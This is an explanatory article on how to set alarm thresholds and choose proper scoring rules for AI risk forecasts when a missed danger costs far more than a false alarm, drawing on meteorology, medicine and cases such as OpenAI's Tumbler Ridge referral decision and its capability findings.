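# Scoring AI risk forecasts when false reassurance costs far more than false alarm

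## Forecasts, errors and scores: the background

A forecast of risk from artificial intelligence (AI) can be wrong in two ways. It can fail to warn of a real danger, which is called false reassurance or a miss, or it can raise a false alarm by warning of a danger that is not real. The two errors rarely cost the same, and for some AI risks a miss may cost a thousand times as much as a false alarm, or more. The cost ratio, R, is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Meteorologists, doctors and statisticians worked out much of the theory for unequal costs long before anyone applied it to AI. The theory bears on where to set an alarm, how to grade a forecaster and how to train the models that now do some of the forecasting.

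In a recent case of this kind, an automated system at OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, detected a user's account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had seen no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, five of them children at a secondary school. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026).

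A needless referral would have used some police time, exposed a harmless person's private conversations, and perhaps brought officers to their door. A company with hundreds of millions of users would do this harm many times over if it referred people freely. Nobody can know whether a call in June would have stopped a shooting the following February, so the harm from the miss must be weighted by the chance that an alarm would have averted it. Even a small chance of preventing eight deaths far outweighs one unnecessary police visit.

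The evidence met OpenAI's threshold for banning the account but not its threshold for referring it. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its referral criteria more flexible, had brought in mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases, and would refer the same account if it found it today.

### Flags, verdicts and probabilities

The Tumbler Ridge account was found by a misuse detector, a classifier that flags requests or conversations in which someone seeks harmful help from an AI model. A reviewer is usually the first person to act on a flag. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's trained staff read flagged material in context, then dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case for a fuller investigation. The company notifies police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

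A capability finding is a developer's or evaluator's conclusion on whether a model has a given dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and can determine whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for deeper research. The group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. A capability threshold is a level of skill in the model, whereas an alarm threshold is the probability above which raising the alarm has the lower expected cost. The framework addresses "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so wrongly finding that a model has not crossed a threshold could be very harmful.

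Developers sometimes act before they are sure. In 2025 OpenAI treated its gpt-5-thinking model as High capability in biology and chemistry while conceding that it had no "definitive evidence" for this. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Critical, the top level of OpenAI's framework, roughly means in cybersecurity that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring of the model. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model, now named GPT-6 Astra, did meet the Critical threshold. One correct alarm is weak evidence that OpenAI had set its threshold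 for raising an alarm in the right place, but "cannot rule out" is plainly a standard for a developer that fears misses more than false alarms. False reassurance can arise when a developer finds that a model falls below a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a finding of this kind. It rates three models High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but finds that none of them reaches High in AI self-improvement.

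Risk forecasts come as probabilities. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people chosen for their record of accurate prediction. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast among 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity was a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths,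 rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities.

No particular person or institution has to act on AI risk forecasts. A legislator, a charitable funder and a developer's safety team may all read the same 1% estimate, each with different consequences in mind.

### The four outcomes of an alarm

Suppose a misuse detector screens 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. These numbers are invented, but the proportion is plausible for a rare kind of misuse.

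| | Danger real | Danger not real |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 hits | 999 false alarms |
| No alarm | 10 misses | 98,901 correctly left alone |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the danger is real, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, here 98,901 of 99,900, or 99%.

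Both of those last figures look good, but only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, point to a real danger, because the base rate is so low. If 10,000 of the conversations were dangerous instead of 100, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 9,000 hits and 900 false alarms, and 91% of the flags would be right. A reviewer who finds that most flags are wrong has therefore learned very little about whether the detector is bad.

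Filling in all four cells requires knowing the truth about the cases that raised no alarm, which is often unknown. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, published no baseline to compare them with. The number of referrals is only the total of the table's top row, which isn't enough to calculate sensitivity or specificity.

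### Calibration and discrimination

Probabilities need different tests, because a forecast of 20% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. Someone who gives 20% to 50 separate events is calibrated at that level if about 10 of them happen. If 25 happen, the forecasts were far too low.

A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for making decisions. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "climatological" forecast, which assigns the same probability to every case. This forecast lacks discrimination, the ability to separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not.

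Suppose three forecasters each assess the same 100 AI models, of which 20 turn out to have some dangerous capability:

- Forecaster A gives 20% to every model. That is calibrated, with no discrimination at all.
- Forecaster B gives 70% to 20 models, of which 14 have the capability, and 7.5% to the other 80, of which six do. That is calibrated too, and it separates the cases fairly well.
- Forecaster C gives 2% to each of the 20 dangerous models and 1% to each of the 80 harmless ones. The ranking is flawless and the probabilities are badly wrong.

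Anyone who follows C and acts only on risks above 5% would ignore all 20 dangerous models. Medical statisticians worry about this kind of failure. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) repeats a description of calibration as the "Achilles heel" of predictive analytics, since a miscalibrated model can lead doctors to treat too many patients or too few. C's fault is easy to correct once noticed, because reading 2% as "almost certainly dangerous" would make C the best forecaster of the three.

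### Two scores, and why they reward honesty

A score puts a single number on a forecast once the outcome is known. Write *p* for the reported probability, and let *y* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared error:

Brier score = (*y* − *p*)²

The logarithmic score, or log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

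Log loss = −ln(*p*) if the event happened, −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss, and scores are usually averaged over many forecasts. Take a forecast of 10% that a model has a dangerous capability. If the model has it, the Brier score is 0.9² = 0.81 and the log loss is −ln(0.1) = 2.30. If it does not, the scores are 0.1² = 0.01 and −ln(0.9) = 0.105. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit and is infinite when something happens after a forecast of exactly zero.

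The table below shows the results for the three forecasters, with discrimination measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case received a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half.

| Forecaster | Calibrated | AUC | Mean Brier score | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20% for all | Yes | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
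| B: 70% or 7.5% | Yes | 0.81 | 0.098 | 0.34 |
| C: 2% or 1% | No | 1.00 | 0.192 | 0.79 |

C has the best AUC but the worst score on the other two measures. Those two measures combine calibration with discrimination, so C's score of 0.192 doesn't show that its ranking is perfect. This is one reason *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* recommends reporting calibration and discrimination separately.

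The Brier score's main attraction is what it does to incentives. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is *q* and considers reporting some other number, *p*. The score will be (1 − *p*)² with probability *q*, and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*. Its expected value is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term, *q*(1 − *q*), does not depend on the report. The other term is a square, so it is smallest when *p* = *q*. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe, and a score with this property is called proper. For example, with a belief of 10%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.09, a report of 0% has 0.10 and a report of 30% has 0.13. Log loss is also proper, because the derivative of its expected value, −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero only at *p* = *q*.

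Reasonable-looking scores can fail this test. One example is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, or *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*). When *q* is below one half, this grows with *p*, so the best report is zero. A forecaster graded this way would do best to call every danger impossible unless it seemed more likely than not, which is an especially bad habit to teach when misses do far more harm than false alarms.

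### Estimating, deciding and grading

People often confuse the three jobs discussed so far: estimating how probable the danger is, deciding what to do given that estimate and how bad each kind of error would be, and later grading the estimate against what happened. The person who decides may not be the one who made the estimate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* similarly separates estimates from decisions in its five groups of performance measures. Discrimination and calibration concern the estimate, classification and clinical utility concern the decisions made with it, and "overall" measures such as the Brier score summarise the quality of the probabilities in one number.

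The Tumbler Ridge case is hard to judge partly because it is difficult to separate the first two jobs, estimating the danger and deciding what to do about it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on suits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the suits are right, the people who estimated the danger did their job and the decision was wrong. On OpenAI's account, either the estimate was too low, which calls for better reading of conversations, or the threshold for a referral was too high, which calls for lowering it.

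The unequal costs of misses and false alarms could enter into any of these jobs. A cautious forecaster might build them into the estimate, and say 10% while believing 1%. A decision-maker might leave the estimate alone and act at a lower probability; if the estimate is calibrated, the right alarm threshold is *t* = 1/(1 + R), or about 0.1% when R is 1,000. A grader might penalise misses more heavily, or choose a score that gives more weight to the thresholds at which people will act. Each adjustment is a form of caution, but if everyone makes one at once, the same cost gets counted two or three times. Suppose R is 1,000 and a reviewer privately puts a danger at 0.05%. That is below the threshold, so doing nothing has the lower expected cost. If the reviewer reports 0.5% to be safe, a colleague who has already lowered the threshold to allow for the cost of misses will raise an alarm that neither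 would defend if both knew the reviewer's private estimate.

### Accuracy prices both errors alike

Evaluators can also leave out the costs of errors without noticing, by using accuracy, the share of cases that a classifier gets right. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy implicitly treats both kinds of error as equally costly. The paper assigns a cost of *c* to a false alarm and 1 − *c* to a miss, so that R = (1 − *c*)/*c*, and averages the costs over all cases. When *c* is one half, each error costs one half, and accuracy equals 1 minus twice the average cost. Ranking classifiers by accuracy is therefore the same as ranking them by cost with R set to 1. Flores and colleagues observe that in criminal sentencing, this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release.

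The detector in the earlier table gets 98,991 of its 100,000 cases right, an accuracy of just under 99.0%. A detector that never raises an alarm misses all 100 positive cases but has an accuracy of 99.9%. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 1,000 for a miss, the working detector's total penalty is 10 × 1,000 + 999 = 10,999, and the silent detector's is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. The silent detector is more accurate, but its penalty is about nine times as large.

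Accuracy is nevertheless the default in much of machine learning. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to extract the metrics from 2,610 papers at three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML, a leading general machine learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency; more than half of the papers used it. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health, AUC was more popular. Proper scores were rare, with the Brier score appearing in under 15% of papers and log loss in under 5%. The model may have misread some papers, but hardly enough to explain so wide a gap. Researchers commonly train their models on log loss but then choose among the finished models with a measure that discards the probabilities. The survey covers academic research on classifiers in general, so it does not show how AI developers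 grade their own misuse detectors.

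## Setting the alarm threshold from the costs

Suppose a decision-maker believes that a danger is real with probability *p*, and must either raise an alarm or stay silent. Count all costs in units of one false alarm, so that a miss costs R. Staying silent does harm only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is *p*R. Raising the alarm is a mistake only if the danger is not real, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

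*p*R > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* > 1/(1 + R)

The right-hand side is the alarm threshold, *t*.

| Cost ratio (R) | Alarm threshold (*t*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

If a missed danger costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm (R = 1,000), staying silent about a danger with a probability of 0.5% has an expected cost equal to 5 false alarms, while raising an alarm has an expected cost of about 1. At the alarm threshold *t*, the odds are R to 1 that the alarm is false, so anyone who sets R at 1,000 accepts, at the margin, 1,000 false alarms for each real danger caught. When R is large, *t* is close to 1/R, so guessing R ten times too high makes the threshold about ten times too low.

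Errors of that size can change whether a forecast justifies an alarm. The LEAP experts' median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For a reader whose R is 1,000, the first figure is just below the alarm threshold and the second is ten times the threshold. If R is really 2,000, both are above it.

The derivation assigns no cost to hits or correct silence, but a correct alarm usually has some cost. Flores and colleagues give a general formula that uses the values of all four outcomes. In it, the cost of a miss is how much more silence costs than an alarm when the danger is real, and the cost of a false alarm is how much more an alarm costs than silence when there is no danger. If much of an attack's harm would have occurred even with an alarm, counting the whole harm as the cost of a miss makes R too high.

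The formula also assumes that *p* is calibrated, though mainly near the threshold. Flores and colleagues note that a classifier can support the best decisions at one threshold while being miscalibrated everywhere else, provided that it puts cases on the correct side. With R at 1,000, a forecaster who reports 30% when the truth is 60% does no damage, because both figures are above the threshold. But reporting 0.05% when the truth is 0.5% puts the forecast below the threshold, so no alarm is raised when one should be.

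### Alarms that prevent only part of the harm

Meteorologists reached a similar threshold by thinking about protection instead of errors. They used a cost-loss model, which Flores and colleagues trace to Anders Ångström in 1922 and Allan Murphy developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In this model, a decision-maker can pay K to protect against bad weather, or pay nothing and lose L if it comes. If the probability of bad weather is *p*, going without protection loses *p*L on average, so protection is worth buying when *p* is greater than K/L.

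*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) applies the cost-loss model to preparing for severe influenza seasons in the United States. One forecasting model covered seven seasons, of which only the last was severe. It gave that season a 54.5% chance of being severe, one normal season 38.5%, and each of the others less than 10%. A health agency with K/L at 0.5 would have prepared only for the severe season. With K/L at 0.3, it would also have prepared for one normal season. With K/L at 0.01, it would have prepared every year, so the forecasts would have made no difference to its decisions.

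Preparation rarely prevents the whole loss. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, therefore split the loss from a flood into an avoidable part and an unavoidable part, and divide the cost of acting by the avoidable part alone. If an alarm prevents a fraction *e* of the loss, the rule becomes

raise the alarm when *p* > K/(*e*L)

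This agrees with *t* = 1/(1 + R) when R is calculated from cost differences. A miss costs L, and a hit costs K plus the unprevented loss, (1 − *e*)L, so a miss costs *e*L − K more than a hit. A false alarm costs K more than correctly raising no alarm. Dividing the first difference by the second gives R = *e*L/K − 1.

A weaker response to an alarm prevents less of the loss and so raises the threshold, however large the harm. Suppose the loss is 10,000 and the alarm costs 1. If the alarm prevents half the loss, the threshold is 1/5,000, or 0.02%. If it prevents only a hundredth, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%, which is fifty times higher. If it prevents less than a ten-thousandth, the alarm costs more than it could save and is not worth raising even when the danger is certain.

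In the Tumbler Ridge case, *e* is the chance that a referral would have prevented the shooting. The same reasoning explains why two readers of one forecast can reasonably act differently. *e* is high for a developer that can withhold a dangerous model and low for a charity that can only publish a warning about it. The charity's alarm may also cost much less, so its threshold isn't necessarily higher than the developer's.

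Minimising expected cost suits people who face many similar decisions and can absorb the bad outcomes. Others may care more about the worst case. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the potential loss. Expected losses over a month are lowest when the warning system flags about 8% of harmless days. Someone worried about an unusually bad month would instead minimise a high percentile of the month's losses, which is lowest when the system flags 23% of harmless days. Aversion to large losses therefore justifies more false alarms than the formula for *t* allows, and including that aversion in R as well would count it twice.

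### Where the cost ratio comes from

The most direct way to get R is to list the costs. For influenza, Gerlee and colleagues list publicity campaigns, extra vaccine doses and the staff to give them on one side, and hospital care, lost wages and damage to health on the other. They think the ratio can't be found exactly but can be estimated once health economists have put a monetary value on the damage to health. An AI developer could make a similar list, setting reviewers' time, delayed releases and harm to people wrongly flagged against the deaths or damage that an alarm might prevent.

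Another way is to ask decision-makers for the probability at which they would be indifferent between acting and not acting. If that probability is *t*, then R is (1 − *t*)/*t*. For tuberculosis, the two methods have given very different results. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports that calculations from death and illness put the threshold for treating pulmonary tuberculosis at about 2–3%, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20–50%. The calculated thresholds imply that a missed case is 32 to 49 times as bad as needless treatment, while the physicians' stated thresholds imply that it is 1 to 4 times as bad.

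The doctors' estimates of the individual risks were close to those in the medical literature, so the gap arises when they combine those risks into a threshold. de Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors count a death caused by unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. This might be a bias or a considered moral view. If it is a moral view, the calculation left out something that matters to the people who must act on the result.

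In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023), groups of postgraduate students with healthcare experience listed the harms of wrongly acting and of wrongly failing to act. They removed overlaps and discussed the list, and then each student divided 100 points among the harms. The threshold is the share of points given to harms from false alarms. One group, deciding when to switch HIV patients to second-line drugs, gave 24.3 points to the harms of switching needlessly and 75.7 to the harms of failing to switch, so its threshold was 24.3% and its R was about 3. A second group set a threshold above 40% for the same decision.

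This method would work poorly at the ratios that matter for severe AI risks. If R is 1,000, all the harms of a false alarm together should receive a tenth of a point out of 100. A participant who gives them one point lowers R to 99.

People can accept high ratios when the question is concrete. In *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, Pillay, Guitard and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of what women would tolerate from mammograms. They found with low certainty that most women accept at least a few hundred false positives to prevent one death from breast cancer. They could not determine where acceptance stops, so a few hundred is a lower bound on R for these women.

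Analysts can also infer R from past decisions. In one study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, doctors chose whether to treat hypothetical patients with varying probabilities of tuberculosis. The implied threshold was 3.4% for unstable hospital patients with HIV and 79.6% for stable ones. An organisation that copied R from one setting to the other would therefore make serious mistakes.

Past decisions reflect skill as well as costs. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) estimates that radiologists regard a missed pneumonia as worse than a false diagnosis, and that less skilled radiologists respond by diagnosing on weaker signs. Someone who looked only at how readily each radiologist diagnoses pneumonia could mistake lower skill for a greater fear of misses. Decisions also reflect the decision-maker's own losses, which can differ from the public's.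 A developer loses revenue when it delays a release but bears only part of the public's loss from an attack, so its past decisions may imply a much lower R than the public would choose.

When the cost ratio is 1,000 or more, listing costs looks like the best starting point, since few people have useful intuitions about the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%. The organisation can then check the resulting threshold against its past decisions. If the list implies a threshold of 0.1% and the organisation has never acted below 20%, either the list is missing something or the organisation has been too slow to act.

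### When the cost ratio is uncertain

None of these methods gives a single reliable number, so a range is safer. If R is between 100 and 10,000, the threshold is between 0.01% and 0.99%. A forecast of 3% then warrants an alarm and a forecast of 0.001% does not, wherever R falls in that range. The exact value of R matters only for forecasts between the two thresholds. Flores and colleagues also use such ranges in scoring, by averaging a forecaster's decision losses over only the plausible thresholds.

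Someone who must act on a forecast inside the range still needs one threshold, and the midpoint may be the wrong choice. Suppose R is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000. If a false alarm certainly costs 1 and the harm of a miss is uncertain, a miss costs 5,050 on average and the threshold is about 0.02%. If a miss certainly costs 10,000 and the harm of a false alarm is uncertain, a false alarm costs either 100 or 1, which averages 50.5, and the threshold is about 0.5%. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 25 even though the range of R is the same. For severe AI risks, the harm of a miss is usually more uncertain, which favours the lower threshold, but the cost of a false alarm that delays a widely used model is also uncertain.

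### Several responses, several thresholds

An alarm need not be all or nothing. A developer worried about a new model can test it further, restrict who may use it, or withhold it. Each response has its own cost and prevents its own share of the loss. A stronger response is worth its extra cost when

*p* > (extra cost) / (extra share of the loss prevented × L)

The figures below are invented, and L is again 10,000. Testing prevents harm only if its results lead to a stronger response in time. The figures for its cost and for the share of loss it prevents both take this into account.

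| Response | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Threshold if the alternative is doing nothing | Threshold if the alternative is the response above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test more | 0.1 | 20% | 0.005% | – |
| Restrict access | 1 | 50% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Withhold release | 50 | 95% | 0.53% | 1.1% |

At a probability of 0.8%, withholding the model is better than doing nothing, but restricting access is better still. A developer that considers only release or no release would withhold the model and be more cautious than the risk justifies. At 0.1%, the same developer would release it without restrictions and accept too much risk. Laugesen and colleagues found a related problem with river forecasts. When users' protection is expensive relative to the damage, treating a graded decision as a yes-or-no one gave a misleading picture of the value of forecasts more than a week ahead.

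Doctors have worked out the thresholds for testing in more detail. If a test is free and harmless, and the doctor will follow its result, de Rooij and colleagues give formulas that reduce to these:

Test instead of doing nothing when *p* > (1 − specificity) / (1 − specificity + sensitivity × R)

Act without testing when *p* > specificity / (specificity + (1 − sensitivity) × R)

With R at 1,000, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, testing is best when the prior probability of danger is between about 0.001% and 0.98%. Outside that range, the result would not change the decision, because the danger is either too improbable to act on even after a positive result or too probable to ignore even after a negative one. If the test costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, the range narrows to between 0.012% and 0.88%, with the larger proportional change at the lower end. Without a test, the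 only threshold for acting would be 0.1%.

OpenAI's handling of Astra, with a partial pause and closer monitoring, was a graded response.

### When the cost of a miss has no limit

As R grows, the threshold falls towards zero. If R has no limit, the rule requires an alarm for every danger with a probability above zero. We can rule out few dangers completely, so the rule would almost always require an alarm, even with almost no evidence.

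The objection is that tiny probabilities of vast harm would then dominate every choice, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. An advocate could make up for weak evidence by describing a larger catastrophe, since making the harm ten times larger has the same effect as making it ten times more probable. Forecasting skill would not matter, because the best and worst forecasters would both prompt an alarm every time. The rule can also give no answer at all. Withholding a model might, with some tiny probability, delay a defence against another catastrophe, and if both losses are infinite, alarm and silence have the same infinite expected loss.

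The objection is weak when R is 1,000, because people routinely insure themselves against risks of 0.1%. It is much stronger when R is a billion, because the decision then depends on distinguishing a probability of one in a billion from one in ten billion, and no record of past forecasts could show that anyone can do that.

One reply is to count the full cost of false alarms. An estimate of the cost of withholding a model may include the developer's lost revenue but omit the benefits that users lose. If the full cost is a hundred times the estimate, the threshold is also a hundred times higher. False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, by Roulston and Smith, adds this effect to the cost-loss model. Once the effect is included, cases can no longer be decided separately, because the cost of one more alarm depends on how many came before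 it. Counting the full cost doesn't fully answer the objection, since a finite cost of false alarms cannot offset an infinite loss.

Stephenson assumes that losses have a finite upper bound, so K/L, the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent, cannot approach zero however extreme the event. When an event is rare enough that its base rate is below K/L, never acting has a lower expected cost than always acting. A warning system is then worth having only if its warnings are strong evidence of danger. With a base rate of one in a million and K/L at 0.001, the system must flag real dangers at more than about 1,000 times the rate at which it flags harmless cases. A detector that catches 90% of real dangers could flag no more than 0.09% of harmless cases.

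A cap treats all harms above it as equal. If the cap is a million deaths, a danger to a billion people gets the same threshold as a danger to a million. Any particular cap is also hard to defend. Setting it at the number of people now alive, which may seem natural, leaves out future generations, whose loss some people consider the worst part of extinction.

The remaining reply avoids putting a number on the harm of a miss. The decision-maker fixes a tolerated miss rate, such as 5% of real dangers, and then chooses the rule that gives the fewest false alarms within that limit. This is called the Neyman-Pearson approach, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Researchers usually limit false positives and then minimise misses, but the same mathematics applies when the two are swapped. The best rule flags a case when its likelihood ratio exceeds some cut-off. The likelihood ratio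 is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not.

Fixing a tolerated miss rate implies a value of R even if nobody states one. Suppose a detector meets the 5% limit by flagging every case with a likelihood ratio above 10. If the base rate is 0.1%, the odds of danger are 1 to 999 before the evidence and 10 to 999 at the cut-off. That is a probability of about 1%, which is the right threshold for an R of about 100. If the base rate is 0.001%, the same cut-off corresponds to a probability of about 0.01% and an R of about 10,000. A decision-maker who fixes the miss rate gives up control of the implied R and of the number of false alarms, which may be more than reviewers can handle. Tolerating no misses at all would usually bring back the constant alarm.

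The tolerated error can instead be the chance that a particular approval is wrong, rather than the miss rate, which is the share of all real dangers that go unflagged. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, derive a rule for approving a factory process when the probability that it falls short of the required standard is at most 1/(1 + R), where R here is the cost of a wrong approval divided by the cost of a wrong rejection. A manager can set either the tolerated probability or the cost ratio, since each determines the other. Under their normal approximation, the measured quality must exceed the requirement by about 3.1 standard errors when R is 1,000, and by only about 4.8 when R is a million. Larger samples shrink the standard error and therefore the required margin.

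Checking a miss rate requires cases in which the danger is known to be real. A developer can collect dangerous conversations and test a misuse detector on them. But nobody has a collection of past AI catastrophes on which to test forecasts of future ones, so no one can verify that those forecasts meet a target miss rate. The decision-maker still has to assign a finite loss to each type of error.

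## Choosing a score that is honest and matches the costs

The most obvious way to build unequal costs into a score is to multiply the penalty for misses. Suppose a grader multiplies the Brier score by *w* whenever the danger turns out to be real, and leaves it alone otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* then has an expected score of

*wq*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

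The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(1 − *q*)*p* − 2*wq*(1 − *p*). This is zero, and the expected score is at its lowest, when

*p* = *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

Log loss with the same multiplier gives the same formula. Unless *w* is 1, the best report differs from the belief, so the weighted score is not proper. In terms of odds, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their honest odds of danger multiplied by *w*. If *w* is 1,000, a forecaster who believes the odds of danger are 1 to 1,000 does best by reporting even odds.

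| Belief (*q*) | Best report (*p*) when *w* = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 99.1% |

A reader who knows *w* can undo the distortion with the inverse formula:

*q* = *p* / (*p* + *w*(1 − *p*))

This recovers the belief only if the forecaster has followed the incentive exactly. If someone moves a forecast only halfway toward the report that scores best, out of caution or embarrassment, the reader can't tell what they believe. Rounding also loses more information than usual. If forecasters report whole percentages, a report of 99% corresponds to a belief of about 9%, and every belief above about 17% becomes 100%.

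A reader who doesn't know about the multiplier will count the cost of misses twice. If R and *w* are both 1,000, the reader should raise the alarm when the distorted report exceeds 50%. A reader who applies the usual threshold of 0.1% to the distorted report will raise the alarm whenever the forecaster believes the probability exceeds about one in a million. Class weighting distorts a classifier's probabilities in the same way.

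### Every proper score is a sum of decision losses

A better method starts from the decisions that people make with a forecast. Take a single reader, who raises the alarm when the reported probability *p* is above some threshold *c*. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, define the loss at that threshold as

- 1 − *c* if the danger is real and *p* is at or below *c* (a miss)
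- *c* if the danger is not real and *p* is above *c* (a false alarm)
- 0 otherwise

As before, R is (1 − *c*)/*c*, and *c* is the alarm threshold. The two costs add up to 1, and dividing the loss by *c* converts it back to units of one false alarm.

Now imagine a reader at every threshold between 0 and 1, and add up all their losses, giving each threshold a weight ω(*c*) that is zero or more:

Score = ∫₀¹ (loss at threshold *c*) × ω(*c*) d*c*

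Any score of this form is proper, meaning that a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* can't lower their expected loss by reporting a different number. Reporting *q* puts the forecast on the right side of every reader's threshold. Reporting a different number, *p*, puts it on the wrong side of each threshold *c* between *p* and *q*, and each of these errors raises the expected loss by the distance between *q* and *c*.

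Conversely, every proper score is a weighted sum of this kind, apart from added constants and some technical conditions. Shuford, Albert and Massengill published a version of this theorem in 1966, and Leonard Savage published another in 1971. Mark Schervish gave the most general form in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), and Flores and colleagues credit him with recognising the sum as a collection of decisions with different cost ratios. The threshold weight, ω(*c*), sets how much the score counts decision errors at each possible alarm threshold.

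The Brier score comes from a constant weight. If the danger is real, a report of *p* causes a miss for every reader whose threshold is between *p* and 1. With a weight of 1, those losses add up to ∫(1 − *c*) d*c* from *p* to 1, or (1 − *p*)²/2. If the danger is not real, the report causes a false alarm for every reader whose threshold is below *p*, and those losses add up to *p*²/2. Doubling the weight to 2 gives (1 − *p*)² and *p*², which is the Brier score. Log loss comes from the weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which grows without limit as *c* approaches 0 or 1.

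Costs can therefore enter a score through the threshold weights, and forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The grader sets the weights by deciding which readers matter and how much.

Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, illustrate this with storm forecasts for a coastal town. A fisherman who goes out in a storm may lose his boat or his life, so he might stay in port whenever the probability is above 25%. A restaurant owner loses more from a false alarm than from a missed storm. A false alarm keeps tourists away, whereas in a missed storm the tourists already in town spend longer in her fully staffed restaurant. She might therefore cut her staff only when the probability is above 75%. At a forecast of 40%, the fisherman stays in port and the restaurant owner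 keeps her full staff. The Brier score and log loss are both symmetric around 50%, so they give the fisherman's threshold and the restaurant owner's threshold equal weight.

That symmetry is odd for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because it is hard to think of anyone who considers a false alarm 1,000 times worse than a miss. Both scores give that view as much weight as the view that a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm.

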